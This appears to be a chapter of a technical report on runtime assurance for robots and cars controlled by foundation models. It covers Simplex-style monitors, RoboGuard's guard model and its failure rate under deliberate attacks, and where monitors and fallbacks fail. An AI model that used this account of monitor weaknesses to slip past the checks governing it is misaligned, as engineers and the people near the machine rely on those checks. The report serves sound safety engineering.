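In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as run-time protection for machines that use large pretrained models. They separate a model's *capability* from its *authority*. The model may propose any behaviour, but it can affect the machine only while a monitor finds that the conditions for safe operation hold.

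Their approach is *neuro-symbolic*, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. It has four connected parts:

- Learned perception produces a *symbolic world model*, an explicit description of objects, their relations and the uncertainty about them.
- Testing looks for conditions in which the system fails, and sets numerical thresholds for the monitor.
- Formal verification covers the contracts between components and the translations between their representations. It does not have to cover the whole pretrained model.
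- During operation, the monitor blocks or changes individual unsafe actions, or switches to a verified safe controller that can, for example, brake a car or make a drone hover.

Zheng and colleagues would also let language models propose specifications, but would accept them only after independent checks. RoboGuard, by contrast, puts its formulas into effect without checking that they express the designer's rules. Such checks would be difficult for a robot that needs new formulas whenever it finds a new object. Software can check whether a formula is consistent, but cannot easily check whether it captures what a person meant by "respect privacy". Zheng and colleagues recognise this difficulty and include human review among the checks, but a person cannot review every formula while the robot is moving.

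#### Which proposals have evidence behind them?

The agenda is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own. It cites earlier work that tried some of the parts separately:

| Proposal | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Predict danger quickly enough to guide switching | RusTReach combined reachable sets with a learned navigation policy and symbolic planning |
| Turn perception into symbols that rules can use | NeuroSymLand converted a drone's perception into statements about possible landing sites, with probabilities attached |
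| Verify a learned controller together with its machine | Researchers verified safety properties of a learned emergency-braking system, using a model of the vehicle |
| Turn written rules into tests | TARGET translated traffic rules into a restricted language and then into driving scenarios |

Zheng and colleagues cite no test of the complete design. They list as open problems how to write precise specifications from informal requirements and how to preserve meaning between sensors, symbols and physical action. They also leave open how to combine proofs with test results and how to keep a certificate valid while a system changes.

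Under one untested proposal, engineers who update a model would recheck only the affected parts of the safety case if the new model satisfies the same contracts as the old one. This would matter especially to companies that update their models often. A braking system's contract could be a limit on acceleration, but the contract for a vision-language model that names hazards would have to specify how reliably the model recognises them, and engineers would have to measure that reliability again after every update.

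Zheng and colleagues suggest starting with tasks whose results software can check, such as translating code or verifying small guardrail components. The next steps would be to combine evidence across a whole system and then to certify complete autonomous machines. They would leave direct verification of unrestricted general-purpose models until last, and do not consider it necessary for safe deployment.

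### What survives when the model changes

The main argument for using Simplex with these models, as with any other advanced controller, is that the safety proof still holds after the model is retrained. RoboGuard's theorem likewise holds for any planner whose actions RoboGuard can translate into logic.

Agarwal's experiments give some practical support for this. In the test with the longest one-way movement, trimming the VLA's input and halving the number of steps it used to compute each movement hardly changed how often the robot disturbed the hazard. The rate went from 22.4% to 22.9%, although task completion fell by 4.2 percentage points. The VLA's learned parameters stayed the same, so this was a smaller change than retraining.

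The argument does not cover changes to learned models on the trusted side. If engineers replace RoboGuard's root-of-trust model, RoboGuard's theorem still holds, but the measured 2.3% failure rate may not. In the earlier aviation example, the safe side was allowed to miss one dangerous mistake in ten million. The two rates are not directly comparable because RoboGuard's comes from deliberate attacks, but the gap shows how far such a guard is from that level of evidence.

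The planner and its guard can also share a weakness. The root-of-trust model does not receive the user's instructions, so a user cannot manipulate both models with the same text, and the attack tests suggest that this works well. But both models may still fail to recognise the same hazard, which is more likely when both are GPT-4o. Ravichandran and colleagues also warn that a map badly corrupted by an attack or a perception error would cause safety failures.

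Designers can avoid some of this dependence by replacing a rule about meaning with a stricter physical one. A robot that keeps every cup upright does not need to detect which cups are full, just as Perception Simplex does not need to classify an obstacle before braking for it. The robot will carry some empty cups more slowly than necessary, but engineers can check the rule with a tilt sensor and a model of the arm. A physical rule is not enough for a task such as handing someone medicine, because the robot can make every movement safely and still cause harm by handing over the wrong one.

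## Which real robot failures would these frameworks catch?

A SOTER-style module stops a failure that starts in the advanced controller if the decision module can detect the danger and the safe controller can still act on it. Many real failures start elsewhere. No study appears to have measured what share of robot failures such a module would stop. The available evidence is indirect and consists of studies that sort software bugs by cause, records of accidents and rescues, and one experiment with faulty missions.

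### Seven kinds of failure

The table sorts failures by which premise of SOTER's safety theorem they break. The last column is inferred from the theorem, not measured.

| Failure | Example | Premise it breaks | Would a SOTER-style module catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control or planning error | A planner routes a drone through a house | None | Yes, if the error leads towards the edge of the safe set |
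| Late execution | A controller misses its turn on a busy processor | Every node runs on time | Yes if only the advanced controller is late, no if the safe side is |
| Misperception | A detector misses a box | The state estimate is accurate | No, unless the safe side has its own means of detection |
| Unmodelled dynamics or hardware fault | A brake fails | The model of the robot is correct | Only if the safety margin covers the difference |
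| Wrong specification | A robot stops where a truck can't avoid it | The safe set captures the harm | No |
| Unsafe fallback | A drone climbs when it should land | The safe controller keeps the robot safe (P2a) | No, and the takeover can cause the accident |
| Mission-level error | A car skips a required stop | None, but the safe set does not mention the mission | No, unless the designer adds the mission to the safe set |

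Control and planning errors are the only failures these frameworks catch without qualification, and they are the failures Desai and colleagues designed SOTER to handle. The effect of late execution depends on which program is late. A planner that hangs does no harm, but a late safe controller caused the 34 crashes in SOTER's stress test. A hardware fault such as a weak brake uses up the safety margin, as the wet floor did in the earlier wall example.

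### What the bug studies show

Researchers have sorted thousands of bugs in open-source robot software by cause or effect. None of them asked whether runtime assurance would have helped, so every link below between a type of bug and a SOTER module is again an inference.

#### Robots that run on ROS

The newest of these studies covers bugs in the way parts of a robot interact. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found 364 such bugs in ten projects and analysed a random sample of 121. Of these, 83 (69%) arose between ROS nodes, 18 (15%) between software and hardware, and 20 (17%) between the robot and its surroundings.

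They could establish the effect of 86 bugs. The table groups those effects by what a SOTER-style module could probably do about them:

| Effect of the bug | Bugs | Share | Likely result with a SOTER-style module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans, actions that differ from the command, or failure to stop an action | 24 | 28% | Caught if the robot approaches the edge of the safe set |
| Wrong perception or wrong collision warnings | 20 | 23% | Missed if the decision module uses the same data |
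| Software crash | 27 | 31% | Depends on which node crashes |
| Robot does not start, or ignores or rejects a task | 15 | 17% | Usually no danger to catch |

One bug in the first group suits this pattern especially well. An error in Navigation2, a widely used ROS navigation package, left a robot stuck on its last speed command, so it kept driving. In a SOTER module, the decision module would detect that the robot was nearing an obstacle, and the safe controller would publish a new command.

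The same protection can miss another bug, in which the software for a robot arm left an object's shape out of the model it used for collision checks. The arm could hit the object, and a decision module that read the same model would not detect the problem.

Scheduling bugs can also affect the safety components. In 11 of the 121 cases, developers had misused the *executor*, the part of ROS that decides when a node's functions run. Another 12 bugs came from poor synchronisation between threads. In one case, a timer function waited for a second function to finish, but the settings did not allow the two to run at the same time, so both waited for ever. If that happened inside a decision module, the module would never check the robot's state again.

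SOTER could catch some bugs before the robot moves. In eight cases, developers had given the two ends of a channel different names, so messages never arrived. SOTER's topic declarations and compiler checks would probably expose many naming errors, but they would not help with code outside the SOTER program.

#### Self-driving software

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. They labelled each fix by what it changed, and some fixes received several labels:

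| What the fix changed | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Path planning | 22.9% |
| Flow of data between functions | 13.6% |
| Configuration | 7.3% |
| Interaction between modules | 6.5% |
| Interpretation of sensor data | 2.3% |
| Vehicle control | 1.4% |
| Real-time data processing | 1.2% |
| Concurrency | 0.3% |

At first sight, these numbers support the case for runtime assurance, because planning errors are the largest group and the kind that a SOTER module handles best, while sensor and timing problems look rare.

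Several features of the data weaken that reading. The study includes only fixes that changed a single file. Engineers usually retrain a neural network that misses a pedestrian, and that repair may never appear as a small code change. The figures also count repairs, not accidents, and many planning fixes made the car drive better without removing a danger. The share of planning fixes also differed greatly between projects, at 27.3% in Autoware and 9.2% in Apollo.

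In the same data, stopping and parking accounted for 178 of the recorded bug-fix patterns, which suggests that stopping in the right place is not simple. This matters for fallbacks because many safe controllers for cars do little except slow down and stop.

According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), an older study by Tang and colleagues classified 235 bugs in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The largest group (31%) concerned the interface with different car models, and 26% concerned planning and control. Interface bugs can be dangerous for a SOTER module if they change what a command does to the car, because the decision module would then predict the car's motion using a model that doesn't match it.

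#### Drone autopilots

Two recent papers summarise a study of 569 bugs in the drone autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports that 168 of them, or 30%, were specific to drones. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) lists eight categories of these bugs, including wrong parameter limits, mathematical errors, mismatches between hardware and software, and faulty initialisation. Many bugs of these kinds are in the autopilot itself. If both controllers send commands through the same autopilot, a bug there can affect the safe controller as much as the advanced one.

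*Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also recorded how serious each bug was. It reviewed 394 reports about the same two autopilots from 2016 to 2019 and kept 215 after removing duplicates, vague reports and problems with development tools. Logic errors made up 68% of the bugs. *Sensor bugs*, in which the software mishandles a sensor failure, made up 20% of all bugs but 40% of those that caused a crash. About 90% of the logic errors had no visible symptoms, while about a third of the sensor bugs had serious ones.

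Counting all bugs can therefore make runtime assurance look more useful than it is. In these autopilots, faults that can corrupt the state estimate were twice as common among the bugs that caused crashes as among bugs in general. A SOTER module helps least against such faults, unless its safe side has independent sensors or one of the remedies for misperception described earlier. However, the sample includes only 44 sensor bugs, and both autopilots have changed a great deal since 2019.

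### The F-16's collision avoidance system

Auto GCAS, the system that rescued the student pilot over Arizona, has the strongest field record of any runtime assurance system in this report. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported before the system entered service that it uses the aircraft's position and a digital terrain map to predict whether the F-16 is about to hit the ground. If so, it starts the roll and pull-up described earlier.

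#### The record of saves

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system, began to see it installed on F-16s in September 2014. An undated web page, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. Other counts differ slightly, probably because they date from different times:

- An earlier statement by AFRL gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots.
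- The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.
- A press report, EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, gives 12 F-16s and three F-22s, a different fighter with a version of the system.

Calling an event a save means judging what would have happened without the system, and some cases support that judgement better than others. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science about two pilots who lost consciousness over a test range in Nevada. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke up during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. In another case, the system pulled an aircraft out of a steep ground attack moments before it would have crashed, according to a later article in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

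Some pilots recover without Auto GCAS. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 that lacked it, and the aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that repeated radio calls from another pilot woke him in time. A few of the pilots Auto GCAS is credited with saving might also have recovered without it.

The public counts of saves also leave out failures. AFRL states that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents. The 98% figure is the developer's own estimate. To test it, researchers would need the number of equipped aircraft that still hit the ground and the number of unnecessary takeovers, which the public counts omit.

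Even so, at least ten aircraft on operational or training flights returned after the system took control, which is much stronger evidence than a simulation. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the US Navy will also install the system on two types of jet.

#### Why the task suits the pattern

Auto GCAS succeeds partly because its task satisfies SOTER's premises unusually well:

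- *The harm is easy to specify.* The aircraft must not hit the ground.
- *The danger stays still.* Engineers can map the terrain before the flight, so the system does not have to recognise it with a camera.
- *A safe way out almost always exists.* The sky above a fighter is usually empty, and the aircraft has enough thrust to climb into it.
- *Engineers know the aircraft well.* Decades of flight data show how an F-16 responds to a roll and a pull-up.
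- *The two controllers fail for different reasons.* A pilot who passes out does not damage the computer that performs the recovery.

A delivery robot in a crowded corridor has few of these advantages. People move, a detector has to find them, and stopping may block someone's way.

Auto GCAS also shows why a good switching rule matters to pilots. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that operates its fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Fighters often fly low on purpose, so a cautious rule would interrupt many legitimate manoeuvres, and pilots might switch the system off.

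Avoiding the ground is harder when other aircraft are nearby, because a pull-up that avoids a mountain could lead into another aircraft. The Air Force developed a separate system, Auto ACAS, to prevent collisions in the air, and then began work on an integrated version that handles both dangers. Combining two SOTER modules poses the same problem when their safe controllers would move the same machine in different directions.

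Auto GCAS also depends on equipment that can fail. After a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea in January 2026, former instructor Huang Yang-te warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. He told NOWnews that the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it cannot act if that computer has failed.

### When the fallback is the hazard

If the safe controller does not satisfy P2a, even a perfect decision module can turn a recoverable problem into an accident. In each case below, it matters whether the machine had a safe state to go to and whether its fallback led there.

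#### A drone that should have finished landing

Taylor and colleagues found a simple example in ArduPilot. In simulation, they switched off a landing drone's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, when it was less than 2 metres above the ground. The software detected the failure and started its standard response of flying home using satellite positioning. Satellite positioning measures height too roughly for a large change of altitude so close to the ground, and the drone crashed.

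A safe state did exist, because the drone could have completed its landing. Taylor and colleagues observed the same kind of mistake in many bugs, where developers had chosen a default action such as "return home" and assumed that the drone could always carry it out. In SOTER's terms, the fallback violated P2a. Trying to prove P2a for every height might have revealed the problem, if the model had included the poor height measurement.

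#### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. It stopped briefly and then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to leave the traffic lane. If the software had classified the crash correctly, the car would have stayed where it was.

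The car was already in the best available state when it first stopped, but the fallback then moved it out of that state. Staying still would have prevented the dragging, though it would not have undone the injuries from the impact.

This accident combined misperception with an unsafe fallback. The state estimate did not include a person under the car, so a SOTER decision module using the same estimate would have allowed the pull-over. If the designers had also made the pull-over the safe controller, the module would have given it full control of the car. To prevent the accident, the car needed either a way to detect the person or a rule to stay still after any collision unless it could confirm that nobody was underneath.

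Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed how the cars respond to such collisions. A rule to stay still isn't always safe either, since a car stopped on a railway crossing or next to a fire has to move. No fallback is safe in every situation, so engineers need reliable information to choose among several.

#### The San Francisco power outage

In December 2025, a large power outage in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo suspended its service during the outage.

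Waymo said in a public statement afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before continuing. The outage produced so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer. Waymo also said that its cars had passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day.

Safe states existed in most of these cases. A car could cross the junction carefully, as thousands did, or wait at the kerb. A car that stopped in the junction was in no immediate danger of hitting anything, so it satisfied a safe set defined only by collisions. But it could delay other drivers and block an ambulance, so the failure involved a wrong specification as well as a poor fallback.

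The outage also exposed a problem that tests of a single car can easily miss. Asking a remote employee for help works well when one car in a hundred needs it, but when every car meets dark traffic lights on the same evening, they all compete for the same few employees. SOTER's composition theorem requires modules to have separate outputs, but it has no condition about people or equipment that many robots share. A designer would have to assume that the employee's answer may arrive late or never, and prove that the car can reach an acceptable place without it.

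The Cruise and Waymo cases show the kind of fallback that a designer could mistake for a safe controller. They are not evidence that the frameworks described here failed, because neither company is known to have built its system on SOTER, ULGEN or any of the others.

#### Faults that hide in safety code

A safe controller does nothing visible for most of a mission, so a fault in it can go unnoticed.

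Dan (2026), in *RoboDx*, studied this effect by putting known faults into the navigation software of a simulated robot and asking AI models to repair it. In one task, the software had two faults. One made the robot steer back to its route too weakly, and the other removed a rule that slowed the robot down while it turned. A hidden test suite drove the robot through 21 missions:

| Faults present | Missions failed |
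|---|---|
| Weak steering only | 6 of 21 |
| Missing speed rule only | 0 of 21 |
| Both | 16 of 21 |

The missing speed rule caused no failure on its own, but it made the weak steering much more dangerous. Dan calls this a *quiet fault*. Speed limits, timeouts and emergency stops can all have quiet faults, because they matter only after something else has gone wrong.

AI models often left such faults in place. On 49 of 50 tasks with two faults, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced repairs that passed every hidden check. Only 17 of those repairs removed both faults, and every fault that remained was a quiet one. The 32 remaining faults overstate the number of real mistakes, since 18 were settings whose correct values the documentation did not give. The model was also told to make minimal changes. Without that instruction, 24 of 50 repairs removed both faults.

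These numbers show that a robot can drive perfectly while part of its protection is missing. Because the faults were artificial, the numbers don't show how often real safety code contains such faults. Ordinary missions mainly exercise the advanced controller, so teams that use a SOTER-style design need to test the safe controller by forcing takeovers, including some while something else is broken.

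### Missions that fail without a collision

A robot can obey every collision rule and still fail at its job. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested whether runtime assurance would detect such failures. They used a highway simulator in which a car had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal before using up a fixed budget. They then corrupted the planner's commands so that the car skipped a checkpoint, headed for a restricted area or wasted too much of its budget.

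They compared six configurations, with 108 faulty runs for each:

| Configuration | Missions completed | Rate of detecting mission faults | Rate of restricted-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Monitor that checks the mission rules at the present moment | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Monitor that predicts driving dangers only | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% | 41% |
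| Simplex for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Monitor that predicts both driving dangers and mission failure | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex design completed no more missions than the unprotected car. It took control an average of 1.4 times per run, but only in response to driving dangers such as a possible collision. It caught none of the skipped checkpoints, entries into restricted areas or wasted budgets.

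That result was certain in advance because the Simplex design's decision module had no information about checkpoints, areas or budgets, so it could not have detected a violation. The experiment shows that a safe set limited to driving leaves the mission unprotected, but it does not show that the Simplex pattern cannot protect a mission. SOTER's battery module already guards a kind of budget, and a designer can treat a restricted area as another obstacle.

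Of the two mission monitors, the one that checked only the present moment detected many faults, but the car using it completed no more missions than the unprotected car. By the time a rule is broken, the car may have driven past the checkpoint or used too much of its budget to recover. SOTER looks ahead for the same reason when it keeps a robot from hitting a wall.

The new monitor completed 52% of missions when it predicted one step ahead and 72% when it predicted four. Predicting six or eight steps ahead added almost nothing. Tsai and Hariri also tried a learned driving program in place of their rule-based planner, with 36 runs for each configuration. The learned program completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with a Simplex design for driving safety, and 75% with the new monitor.

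More than a quarter of the missions still failed with the new monitor. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 of these failures and found that the fallback took over in all of them but could not save the mission. They conclude that the remaining problem is mainly recovery, not detection. This is only partly convincing, because the monitor detected the fault late or not at all in 9 of the 30 cases. The car also broke a driving-safety rule in 24 cases, so the new monitor did not reliably protect the car either.

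The fallback is weak because Tsai and Hariri built it to keep to a lane and slow down. That is a reasonable way to avoid a collision, but it cannot take the car back to a checkpoint it has missed. If the safe set includes only states from which the mission can still succeed, P2a requires a safe controller that can complete the mission from every one of them. Braking does not meet that requirement, so the designer needs a second planner, simple enough to verify, that can find its way through traffic to every remaining checkpoint within the budget.
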